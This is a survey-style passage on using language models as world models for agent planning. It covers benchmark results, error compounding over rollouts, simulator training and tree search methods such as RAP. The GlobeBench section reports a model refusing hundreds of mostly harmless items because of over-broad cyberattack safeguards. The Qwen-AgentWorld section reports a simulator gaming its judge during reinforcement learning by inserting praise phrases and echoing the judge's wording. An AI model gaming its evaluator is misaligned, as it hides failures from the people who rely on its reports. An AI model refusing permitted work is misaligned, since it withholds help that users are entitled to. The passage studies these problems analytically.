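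### Consequences that the newest models miss

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models. It comes from Patronus AI, a company that develops its own world model. Its 1,632 items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. A prediction passes only if it gets every value in the environment's response right, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the fields.

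OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6% of the items, Grok 4.6 passed 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 26.4%. The Claude figure is misleadingly low because the model refused 675 items and each refusal counted as a failure. Nearly all refusals by Claude models came from cyberattack safeguards, which can also block harmless requests. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 45% of the items it did not refuse, although those may have been easier or harder than the rest.

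The success rate depended strongly on what the action changed. Averaged over 20 models, it was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and the model only had to predict the output, about 27% when the action changed only the objects it named, and 5.1% when it also changed other objects. GPT-4 had similar trouble predicting water filling a cup. However, nearly all the items in the last group are long artificial audits that require many correct values at once, so the changes to other objects may not be the main cause of the low rate.

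In one of these audits, the model has to decide which requests a system would approve. The answer depends on a number that the system never displays. Earlier actions set or change this number 49 times over 720 turns. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and applied the approval rules correctly to that wrong number. Even GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of the 76 audits of this type.

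Models can also miss a precondition that an earlier event has broken. In one game, the player had used up a crafting quota set eleven turns earlier. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt to craft an item would succeed, but the game refused it. The opposite error seems rarer in this test. When an action succeeded, the models predicted an error message only about 1% of the time. Saban and colleagues point out, however, that *EnvSimBench* (2026), an earlier test with 400 items, includes cases where a simulator invents a rule violation and blocks a valid action.

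The success rate was also lower when the answer depended on something more than 40 turns back (11%) than when it depended on more recent events (42%). But the difference disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared items built from the same template, so distance alone may matter less than how much the model has to keep track of.

A prompted model is most reliable at predicting the direct effects of an action, such as opening a drawer or loading a truck, on the objects named in the action, provided the prompt includes the current state and the rules. It is much less reliable at predicting indirect effects, working out values that depend on a long calculation, and listing all possible actions.

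More capable models can narrow some of these gaps. GPT-6 Astra passed 34% of the items in which an action changed unnamed objects, compared with 8% for the next best model. Better reasoning cannot recover facts that are absent from both the prompt and the model's training, such as the contents of an unopened file or today's search results. The planner must look up those facts before the model makes a prediction.

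## Do predictions hold up over many steps, and does training help?

Most plans have several steps, so a planner has to chain predictions into a rollout to work out the plan's outcome. A mistake at one step can make later predictions wrong, so single-step scores don't show how reliable the final prediction is.

### The compounding rule

If steps are independent and a model predicts each one correctly with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

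| Accuracy per step | Steps | Probability of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 20 | 36% |
| 99% | 50 | 61% |

The first row uses GPT-4's score for predicting a whole step in the text games of Wang and colleagues. To have a 90% chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake, a model would need to predict 99.8% of single steps correctly.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* applies the rule to the tokens a language model writes, arguing that the chance that its reasoning stays valid falls exponentially with length. It considers world models less prone to this problem because feedback from the environment can correct their internal state. But a world model that runs without feedback has the same problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes compounding error as a long-recognised weakness of planning with any learned model, including those that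 predict video.

The rule is too pessimistic when mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose a model predicts every step correctly in half of its tasks and 98% of steps correctly in the other half, for an average of 99%. Over 50 steps, all runs in the easy half and 36% of runs in the hard half are free of mistakes, for an average of 68%. The rule gives 61%. It also treats any mistake as a failure of the whole run, although many mistakes don't affect the plan.

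### Errors that matter and errors that don't

*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop, the simulated online shop. If a predicted results page leaves out a few products the shopper doesn't want, the agent can still click on the right one, but it can't if the page leaves out the target product. Yet a page missing only the target resembles the real page more closely, because less text is missing. In tests of both kinds of omission, a standard measure of text similarity gave the harmless one 0.86 and the harmful one 0.97. GPT-4o, judging the content, also scored the harmful one higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.47.

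*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* tested how far a single error spreads. The researchers inserted a false weekly loss of $5,000 into the starting state of CEO-Bench, a simulation of running a company. For a model that predicted one step at a time, accuracy was 8 points lower out of 100 at the first step and 12 points lower at the tenth. The drop stayed between 8 and 14 points throughout, so the error persisted but did not compound. A false statement about something that was not scored had almost no effect.

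Errors can also cause further errors, as Sinha and colleagues found when they inserted wrong running totals. In a household simulation, a model that predicts a mug is in the wrong cupboard will probably also mispredict what the agent will see when it opens the right one. A real observation can stop this. If the agent opens the right cupboard and sees the mug, the next prediction starts from the corrected state.

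### How fast accuracy falls

To measure the decline, the same researchers had models predict one fixed observation from one to ten steps beforehand, so a lower score at ten steps could not come from a harder target. The table shows scores out of 100. Scores for SciWorld's science experiments are based on the facts predicted correctly, and those for the company simulation are based on figures such as cash and subscribers. All the models except GPT-5.2 had further training on recorded runs.

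| Method | SciWorld, 1 step | SciWorld, 10 steps | Company, 1 step | Company, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 94.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Final result in a single call | 97.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| List of changes in a single call | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 82.1 | 68.2 | 92.7 | 69.5 |

In the second row, the model received all the actions at once and predicted only the final observation. Accuracy still fell by 14 to 17 points even though no predicted state was fed back as input, so compounding errors are only part of the problem. A model predicting ten steps ahead also lacks the nine observations in between, any of which might have revealed new information.

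In the third row, the model summarised the history as a text state, then listed what each action would change. A program applied the changes, so the model had less to copy. This method had extra training, so not all of the gap between the rows comes from avoiding recursion. In closer comparisons on the company simulation, predicting in a single call gained 0.8 to 3.1 points on average.

Listing only the changes also helped GPT-5.2, although it had usually hurt GPT-4 on single steps that changed the state. Over many steps, a model that rewrites the full state each time has more chances to miscopy it.

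The best method can depend on how many steps ahead the model predicts. On a set of older text adventures, predicting one step at a time was the most accurate way to predict game scores up to five steps ahead. At 20 steps, its average error was 4.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the list-of-changes method.

For planning, a long prediction also has to depend on the actions. The researchers split one company history into three futures, with aggressive growth, cost cutting or a control set of actions, and asked the models to predict the outcome of each. They then checked whether each prediction was closer to its own future than to the other two, after correcting for how similar the futures were. Only the model that listed changes passed, and by a small margin. The models in the first two rows did slightly worse than a forecaster that did not know the company's actions. A model can score fairly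 well at long range by continuing existing trends, but such predictions are of little use for choosing between actions.

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports a gentler decline. For ordinary language models, checks of the simulated state passed 96.1% of the time in the first five turns and 89.4% after turn 25. For masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right, the rate fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. If each error had made every later state wrong, a model that was right 96% of the time per turn would have had only about a 36% chance of a correct state at turn 25.

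### Training on recorded runs

Li and colleagues, whose tests of prompted models appear in the previous section, also trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For training data, they ran GPT-4o as the agent in the real environments, collecting 40,000 runs each in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 in WebShop. They included failed runs so that the data would cover mistaken actions as well as good ones. The models learned to predict the environment's next response from the history and the latest action.

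On single steps, the trained Qwen model gave exactly the right response 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, 98.6% in SciWorld, 79.1% in WebShop and 70.6% in TextWorld. The Llama model's scores were within two points of these.

Accuracy in the first three environments improved little after about 20,000 runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 7 billion. WebShop needed about 70,000 runs and benefited more from a larger model. On a fifth test, which involved imitating the responses of software tools, accuracy was still rising at 160,000 examples. Household environments have a few rules that repeat constantly, while each new shop page or tool can contain facts missing from the training runs.

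### Replaying simulated runs in the real environment

Li and colleagues then had agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained world model. They recorded the actions and replayed them in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start:

consistency ratio = success on replay / success in the real environment

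GPT-4o, for example, completed 29.4% of WebShop tasks when it worked in the real shop. When it worked in the Qwen model's simulation and its actions were then replayed in the real shop, they succeeded in 16.5% of tasks, a ratio of 0.56. The table gives averages over seven agents.

| Environment | One-step accuracy (Qwen) | Success in the real environment | Success on replay (Qwen) | Ratio (Qwen) | Ratio (Llama) |
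|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 | 0.76 |

TextWorld has the lowest one-step accuracy but a much higher ratio than WebShop. By the compounding rule, a model with 70.6% accuracy would get through ten steps without a mistake only 3% of the time. But many of the model's mistakes are differences in wording, which don't affect the agent's actions. The TextWorld tasks may also tolerate prediction errors, because the instructions can list the steps in order, and an agent can follow them whatever the simulation returns.

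In WebShop, the main difficulty is predicting the search results, which depend on a catalogue the model has only partly seen. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio doesn't measure whether the simulation correctly reports that a plan has succeeded, which matters for planning. In TextWorld, GPT-4o mini completed every task inside the Qwen simulation, but only 69% of its action sequences worked on replay, so a planner relying on that simulation would accept many bad plans. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 46% of tasks in the simulation and 58% on replay, which means a planner would reject some good plans.

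The ratio can also hide disagreement about individual tasks, because it compares totals. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 5 in the real environment, and its simulated runs solve tasks 4 to 8 on replay. The ratio is 5/5 = 1, although only tasks 4 and 5 were solved both times. The ratio can even exceed 1. Huang and colleagues therefore use a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks solved in the real environment that are also solved on replay, which is 0.4 in this example. With the same kind of trained Qwen model in WebShop, they measured a pairwise ratio of 0.76 for GPT-4o, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

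### Unfamiliar layouts and unfamiliar agents

A trained model could have memorised its environments instead of learning their rules. Li and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld with familiar types of room in new layouts, and with room types or layouts absent from the training runs. The average ratio stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. This is good evidence that the rules carry over, but the prompt listed every object and the contents of closed cupboards, so the model did not have to guess what a new room contained.

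Predictions held up less well when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. With the Qwen world model, GPT-4o mini's ratio was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop, compared with 0.89 and 0.61 for GPT-5. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker agents taking actions that GPT-4o rarely took when it produced the training runs.

To test the explanation, they trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. For agents that supplied no training runs, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91. GPT-4o mini improved most, from 0.49 to 0.81, but it succeeded on so few tasks that this means about eight more successes out of 200. For the four agents that supplied runs, the average fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79.

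A search program is also an unfamiliar agent in this sense. It may try actions that no sensible agent would take, and a model trained only on competent runs has had few examples of their consequences.

Training on an agent's own attempts at tasks is one way to keep the data in line with its behaviour. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this during reinforcement learning in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. Each attempt yields a reward and a record of what every action led to, but ordinary reinforcement learning makes no direct use of that record. They train the model that chooses the actions to predict these observations too, concentrating on steps where its choice of action was uncertain.

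### Which errors the training corrects

Some parts of an observation, such as a random product code, are unpredictable. Under the usual training objective, the correction for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A random code with p = 0.01 therefore produces about twice the correction of a half-learned fact with p = 0.5, so much of the training goes toward codes that can't be predicted.

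Lu and colleagues use an objective whose correction is p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the code and 0.25 for the fact. They also skip tokens that the model already predicts confidently. A possible drawback is that a real but surprising consequence, such as a rare failure, also starts with a low probability and would get the same small correction.

Other methods score the whole predicted state. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model when its prediction is close in meaning to the real next state. Huang and colleagues instead reward it for preserving the agent's next decision. A separate language model, which stays unchanged, reads the real state and estimates the probability of the action that the agent took next in the record. It then does the same with the predicted state. The reward is

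R = −|log P(action | predicted state) − log P(action | real state)|,

averaged over the tokens of the action. If the recorded action is a click on a product, and the probability is 0.8 after the real page and 0.1 after a page without that product, the reward is about −2.1. If the predicted page lacks only irrelevant products and the probability is 0.78, the reward is about −0.03. A prediction that makes the right action too obvious also loses reward, which discourages simulations that are easier than the real task.

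In WebShop, this training raised the pairwise ratio from 0.35 to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.73 to 0.74 for GPT-5. Exact-match accuracy on single steps rose only from 79.1% to 79.2%, so rollout quality can improve with almost no change in single-step accuracy. But the method depends on the recorded action, so it gives no direct guidance about details that would matter only to a different choice.

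### Qwen-AgentWorld's three training stages

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, the largest of these training efforts, produced simulators with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. It started from existing Qwen models and used more than 10 million recorded runs from terminals, phones, browsers and other computer systems.

In the first stage, the models continued ordinary next-token training on recorded runs and specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. Many tool responses repeat the request, so the team kept them in the history but left most of their tokens out of the training objective.

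The second stage taught the models to reason before predicting. A general reasoning model wrote three attempts at each example, and a judge selected the best one. If the best attempt was still too poor, the team discarded the example, which left 7,094 of the 10,250 examples.

The third stage was reinforcement learning. A language model scored the models' predictions on the five dimensions used in AgentWorldBench, the team's own test of single predictions. These scores made up 90% of the reward, and the rest came from programs that checked whether certain predictions were right. The team used only one step from each recorded run because training soon collapsed when several examples shared the same long history.

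During this stage, the model learned to get higher scores from the judge without predicting any better. It added phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to the simulated responses, or repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. In a planner, this could make a failed action look like a success.

The team made three changes. It checked answers with programs whose results praise could not affect. It instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the response was fully determined, so praise there earned no credit. It also used software to separate the prediction from the model's reasoning, so the judge never received any praise contained in the reasoning.

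On AgentWorldBench, training raised the smaller model's score from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger model's from 54.7 to 58.7, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. The smaller model gained most on software engineering, where its score rose from 47.6 to 65.6. The larger model did not improve on calls to external tools, where it already scored 68.

Training rewarded high scores from the same kind of judge used to measure the gain, so some of the gain may come from learning what such judges score highly. Separate rule-based checks supported the main results, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

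In a further experiment, the team applied the last stage, reinforcement learning, to a model without any simulator training, using only terminal data. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 and its web search score from 20.2 to 32.0, with most of the transfer appearing within the first ten training steps. The model can't have learned what is on the web from terminal records, so the training more likely taught it how to act as a simulator and use knowledge it already had. During reinforcement learning, factuality improved more in relative terms than the other four dimensions, but remained the weakest.

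Since AgentWorldBench supplies the true history before every prediction, these gains don't show whether the models' rollouts also became more reliable.

### Choosing how far ahead to simulate

A planner can simulate part of a task at a time. In the procedure that Zidan and colleagues describe, it simulates a fixed number of steps for several candidate plans, carries out the chosen action, observes the real result and starts again. Errors then accumulate only within each simulation. If the simulation is too short, the planner can miss a later consequence, such as finding out at the checkout that the chosen shirt is over budget.

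Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, measured this trade-off in ALFWorld with a world model trained from Qwen3-8B. The further ahead the model simulated, the fewer facts it predicted correctly. The agent's success rate rose until the model simulated three steps ahead, then fell.

Prediction errors may be only part of the reason performance peaks at three steps. The agent also has to guess its own future actions during the simulation, and a poor guess makes the rest of the simulation irrelevant even if the world model is accurate. The three-step peak is therefore specific to this agent and world model in these household tasks, and a more accurate pair could probably benefit from simulating more steps.

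The best number of steps to simulate also varies within a task. An agent needs little foresight to walk to a table, but may need more before it uses up the only clean cup. In the simpler version of *Imagine-then-Plan*, the agent is prompted before each action to choose how many steps to simulate, which can be zero. It then simulates those steps, looks for problems in the result and decides what to do.

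The trained version learns the choice from expert runs. These show what the expert did but not how far ahead it was worth looking, so Liu and colleagues construct the missing label. At each point in a run, they give the agent simulated futures of different lengths and measure how probable it then considers the expert's action. They choose the length k with the highest value of

log P(expert's action | current state, k simulated steps) − λk,

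where λ is a small penalty for each simulated step. If two steps make the expert's action much more probable and a third adds almost nothing, the label is two. The agent first learns to predict these labels and then practises in the real environment, where reinforcement learning rewards success and charges for each simulated step.

Choosing the length this way gave higher success rates than any fixed length and used far fewer tokens than running a long simulation at every step. It also beat choosing the length at random, so varying the length does not fully explain the advantage. The agent looked further ahead in environments with longer tasks, such as SciWorld. However, the labels measure whether a simulation makes the expert's action more probable, not whether the simulation is correct, so an inaccurate simulation that favours the right action would still count as useful.

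## Does searching through predicted states find better plans?

A rollout follows a single sequence of actions. To find a good plan, a planner usually has to compare several sequences, which means going back to an earlier predicted state and trying a different action from there. The possible futures form a tree with the present situation as its root, where each branch is an action that leads to a predicted state. This tree soon becomes too large to simulate in full. With five possible actions at each step, there are 15,625 sequences of six actions. The planner therefore needs a search method that chooses which branches to simulate.

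### One model in two roles

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which searches a tree of predicted states. RAP uses one language model as both policy and world model, changing only the prompt between the two roles.

In Blocksworld, the world-model prompt states the rules and gives two worked examples of the relevant type of action. In one, the action is to pick up a brown block that is clear and on the table. The example then lists the changes: the hand was empty and now holds the brown block, and the block is no longer on the table or clear. The model has to write the same kind of list for the current state and action.

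To compare branches, the search also needs a reward, which is a number for how good each step looks. RAP can combine several kinds:

- The probability that the model, as policy, gives to the action, expressed as a logarithm.
- The consistency of the prediction. If the model works out somebody's age ten times and gets 28 in eight of them, the reward is 0.8.
- The model's own judgement, measured as the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct.
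- A rule written for the task, such as a count of the goal conditions that the predicted state meets.

For Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues based the reward on the action's probability under the language model and the number of goal conditions met. A state that met every condition earned a very large extra reward, so that the search would choose a plan leading to it. The action's probability was usually a good guide when the goal was a few steps away, but was less reliable when the goal was further away.

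### Monte Carlo tree search

RAP chooses branches with Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced for computer Go and which later became a core part of AlphaGo. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that the version for language models has no opponent, so it looks for a good sequence of the planner's own actions. Hu and Shu point out that RAP, unlike a chess or Go program, also has no perfect world model, so it searches through predictions that may be wrong.

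The search runs for a fixed number of iterations, each with four phases. We can use the three-block problem from the first section as an example, where C starts on A, B starts on the table, and the goal is to stack A on B and B on C.

1. Selection: the search starts at the root and moves down the existing tree, choosing one action at each state, until it reaches a state that it has not yet explored further. Suppose that this is the state in which the hand has just taken C off A.
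2. Expansion: the search adds the possible next actions, which are to put C on the table, on A or on B. The world model predicts the state that follows each of them.
3. Simulation: the search continues from there until it reaches the goal or a limit on the number of actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, leaving out any reward that is expensive to calculate.
4. Back-propagation: the search uses the rewards along the whole path to update the value of every action on it. This value, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s.

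Back-propagation matters because immediate rewards can be misleading. Once C is on the table, stacking either A on B or B on C meets one of the two goal conditions. If B goes on C first, two more actions complete the tower, but if A goes on B first, the planner has to take A off again, and the full plan grows from six actions to ten. With a limit of six, no path that includes this mistake earns the large reward for reaching the goal. Once the search has followed both options, back-propagation therefore gives stacking B on C the higher value.

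During selection, the search has to balance actions that have done well so far against actions that it has hardly tried. RAP uses a standard formula called UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. In each state, it selects the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of visits to the child state that the action leads to, and ln is the natural logarithm. The weight w sets how much the search favours exploration.

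Suppose w = 1 and the search has visited the parent state 10 times. One child has a value of 0.6 and 7 visits, and the other has a value of 0.4 and 3 visits.

| Child | Value | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | √(2.303 / 7) = 0.57 | 1.17 |
| Second | 0.4 | √(2.303 / 3) = 0.88 | 1.28 |

The search visits the second child, although its value is lower. If that visit leaves the second child's value at 0.4, the totals become 1.19 for the first child and 1.17 for the second, and the search returns to the first. With w = 0.5, it would have chosen the first child from the start.

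For an action it has never tried, RAP uses an immediate reward that takes little compute to calculate as the first estimate of Q. This gives the search some guidance from the start, which matters when it has only 10 or 20 iterations. After the last iteration, RAP can return the path with the highest reward from any iteration, which Hao and colleagues found often worked best.

### Results in Blocksworld

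Hao and colleagues ran RAP on LLaMA-33B, an early open-weight model from Meta. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model sees solved examples and writes its own solution step by step. In Blocksworld, those steps are only actions, with no states in between. The problems have at most five blocks, and the table groups them by the minimum number of actions needed to solve them.

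| Method | 2 actions (30 problems) | 4 actions (57 problems) | 6 actions (114 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, ten attempts | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Giving LLaMA-33B ten attempts helped very little, even though a single correct plan counted as a success. RAP's advantage over chain of thought on the same model must therefore come from more than extra attempts.

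With 20 iterations, RAP solved 64% of all the problems (about 128 of 201), a relative gain of 33% over GPT-4, which solved about 97. Nearly all of that gain comes from the shorter problems. Of the 31 extra problems RAP solved, 15 needed two actions, 14 needed four and only 2 needed six. On the six-action problems, RAP solved 42% and GPT-4 solved 40%, and RAP did much worse than GPT-4 on them with 10 iterations. GPT-4 had no search, so the comparison doesn't show what RAP would add to a stronger model.

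A second test used Llama 2 70B and the full Blocksworld set of 602 problems, some of which need 12 actions. RAP ran for 10 iterations. In the easy condition, the solved examples in the prompt needed the same number of actions as the problem, so this setup requires knowing that number in advance. In the hard condition, Hao and colleagues picked the examples at random.

| Condition | Method | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | All |
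|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Chain of thought | 49% | 18% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 8% |
| Easy | RAP | 100% | 99% | 75% | 61% | 32% | 32% | 65% |
| Hard | Chain of thought | 22% | 14% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Hard | RAP | 67% | 76% | 74% | 48% | 17% | 9% | 51% |

RAP was far ahead in both conditions, but it depended on suitable examples. On the longest problems, its success rate fell from 32% to 9% when the examples no longer matched the problems. To reduce this kind of mismatch, Hao and colleagues had already shortened the examples in the prompt as the search went deeper, because a state three actions into a plan is the start of a shorter problem. This improved the results considerably.

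### How much of the gain comes from the predictions?

In Blocksworld, ordinary code listed the legal actions in each state, so the model didn't have to work out which moves the rules allowed. The model predicted only what an action would change, and code then removed the facts that were no longer true, added the new ones and carried over the rest. Code also compared each new state with the goal.

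The code therefore took over listing actions, which Kokel and colleagues found is harder for models than predicting effects. It also removed the risk of miscopying unchanged facts.

A program that can list the legal actions must already contain the preconditions of all four actions. Adding their effects would take a few more lines and make the program an exact world model. An ordinary search program could then use it to solve these problems without a language model, because five blocks can be arranged on a table in only 501 ways. A later method, *Thought of Search*, instead has the language model write such rules as code before the search begins.

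Hao and colleagues removed some of RAP's rewards to test how much each one contributed. RAP's usual combination of rewards scored 88%, which matches its result on four-action problems, so this test probably used those same problems.

| Rewards used | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Action's probability and goal conditions | 88% |
| Both of these and the model's own judgement | 91% |
| Action's probability only | 46% |
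| Goal conditions only | 21% |
| Model's own judgement only | 14% |
| None | 2% |

Without any reward, the search solved almost no problems, even though it still had the legal actions and the predicted states. Predicted states are of little use to a planner that has no way to rank them. The model's own judgement of moves guided the search poorly when used alone, probably because judging a move in Blocksworld requires looking several steps ahead.

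The two useful rewards depend on correct predictions, because code compares the predicted state with the goal and the model rates the next action given that state. A wrong prediction would also lead to a wrong list of legal actions. Tracking the state also let RAP present each state as a new, shorter problem without the history, which made the last few actions of a plan much easier. But the experiment varied only the rewards and always took the state changes from the model, so it can't show whether the search did any better with the model's predictions than it would have with state changes computed by a few lines of code.

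Results on school maths problems better show what the model can do without this help, because no code lists the legal actions or checks the state against a goal. Here an action is a smaller question, such as how old somebody was four years ago, and the state is the set of answers so far. LLaMA-33B solved 29.4% of the problems with chain of thought and 46.8% with a majority vote over ten attempts. RAP with ten iterations solved 48.6%, or 51.6% when it combined the answers from all its iterations.

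The gain over a simple vote was therefore two to five percentage points, compared with a rise from almost nothing to 64% in Blocksworld. The missing code may explain part of the difference, but the base model was also much better at maths than at Blocksworld, which left less room for improvement. On logic puzzles, where the model also made the predictions itself, the share of fully correct proofs rose from 64.8% to 78.8%.

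In *LLM Reasoners*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024), who also developed RAP, compared it with Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial solutions without predicting states. The "state" in Tree of Thoughts is just the list of steps so far. They found that an explicit world model improved results, particularly in tasks involving physical environments. This supports keeping track of the state, whether a language model or a program does it. They also found that, for most tasks, considering more alternatives at each step mattered more than searching further ahead.

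### Guessing where things are

A language model can contribute more when part of the state is hidden. *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLM-MCTS, a method that plans household tasks for a robot that doesn't know where everything is. Code supplies the transition function, which determines what happens when, for example, the robot opens a fridge. The language model supplies an initial belief about where objects are likely to be and a policy that suggests which actions to try first.

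Each simulation starts from one possible arrangement of the house, drawn at random from that belief. If the milk is in the fridge in most of these arrangements, plans that check the fridge first will do well on average. In the selection phase, the search uses the policy's suggestions to spend fewer simulations on actions to which the language model assigns low probability. In tests, the combination did better than both tree search without the language model and the language model alone as a policy.

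RAP uses a language model to predict states that the rules of Blocksworld already determine, while LLM-MCTS uses one to guess things that no rule determines, such as where people tend to keep milk. The accuracy of LLM-MCTS's simulated actions doesn't depend on the language model, so a poor guess wastes some of the robot's time but doesn't make it predict an impossible result.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed that a language model is likely to be more useful as a world model than as a policy when a description of how the world works is much shorter than a description of what to do in every situation. In an airline network of 100 cities with five direct flights from each, a world model needs only the 500 direct flights, and a search can work out the routes. A policy that names the best first flight for every pair of cities needs 9,900 entries. A language model is more likely to have learned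 the shorter list correctly.

Later systems have kept this division of labour. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) uses GPT-4o in both roles in a simulated household and changes how the search estimates the value of a branch. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026), a language model's initial guesses about object locations reduced a robot's planning time, its execution time, and how often it had to replan. The simulated homes came from a dataset that places objects in common-sense locations, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a home where people keep things in unusual places.

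### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In Blocksworld, code can check exactly whether a state meets the goal. For many other tasks there is no such test, so a language model has to judge the branches. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate these judgements need to be. Their tasks were turning questions into SQL database queries and writing short programs that solve maths problems. The steps are pieces of code instead of physical actions, but the search works in a similar way.

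CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight model, wrote the candidate answers, and an evaluator scored them. The simplest method, re-ranking, samples a few complete answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Tree search builds the answer step by step and uses the scores to decide which unfinished answer to extend.

Chen and colleagues controlled the evaluator's accuracy by calculating scores from the correct answers and then inverting some of the scores at random. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when no more than 80% of the scores were right, and began to do better at about 90%. A third method, which repeatedly revises a complete answer, usually had no advantage over re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect.

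Tree search is more sensitive to the evaluator's errors because it relies on the evaluator many times. Suppose a search has to prefer the right branch to a wrong one six times in a row, and the errors are independent. The search succeeds 26% of the time if the evaluator is right 80% of the time, 53% if it is right 90% of the time, and 94% if it is right 99% of the time. Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch it neglected, so its chances should be somewhat better. In the SQL tests, however, it rarely explored alternatives once a wrong partial query had received a high score.

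The language models of the time were mostly not accurate enough. GPT-4 Turbo scored a correct SQL query above an incorrect one about 76% of the time, although it reached 93.8% on the maths programs. On Spider, the easier of two SQL datasets, running the queries raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67% to 90%. The evaluator rejected queries that failed to run, and the model saw the results of the others.

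The next table shows how often each method found the right query on Spider. With no evaluator, CodeLlama-13B's most probable answer was right 62.3% of the time.

| Evaluator | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned to judge queries | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| The same model with execution results | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect evaluator | 71.0% | 76.2% |

With the weakest of these evaluators, tree search did worse than no search. Execution results made tree search worthwhile, but re-ranking still did better and took much less computation. Tree search had a clear advantage only with the perfect evaluator.

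Newer models are probably better judges. But a search selects whatever scores highest, so it tends to pick candidates that the evaluator has overrated. Chen and colleagues warn that exploring more candidates may not help, because some of the new ones will be wrong answers with high scores.

When a planner searches through predicted states, the world model's accuracy limits how accurately the evaluator can judge them. Even an exact test of the goal gives the wrong result if the predicted state is wrong. Li and colleagues' TextWorld model accepted many plans that failed in the real game, and a search through a simulation like that could easily choose one of those plans.

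### Cost and missed solutions

Tree search also needs many more calls to the model. With up to five legal actions in each state, a limit of six actions and 20 iterations, RAP could require as many as 600 state predictions for one Blocksworld problem, although reusing the tree lowers the number. Chain of thought writes only one plan. On the harder SQL dataset, with CodeLlama-13B as evaluator, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 17 seconds per question for re-ranking and 296 for tree search.

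Much of this effort goes into steps where there is little to decide. Before each expansion, *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether the next step needs alternatives. If it doesn't, the search continues along a single line. On maths problems, this check reduced the running time of RAP and two similar methods by 75% to 85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy.

In another version of the check, the model proposes several next steps and the search branches only if they disagree. If three of four proposals amount to the same step, the agreement is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.5, so the search continues without branching. This version also saved time in most of the 14 settings that Li tested, but it was unstable in a few because a small number of problems led to extremely long reasoning steps.

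A search can also stop before it finds a solution that a simpler method would have found. Chen and colleagues examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly and tree search did not. In 17, the evaluator preferred a wrong query. In the other 11, tree search ended without producing the right one. Even a perfect evaluator gives little guidance early on if every unfinished answer scores zero, because the scores don't distinguish between them.

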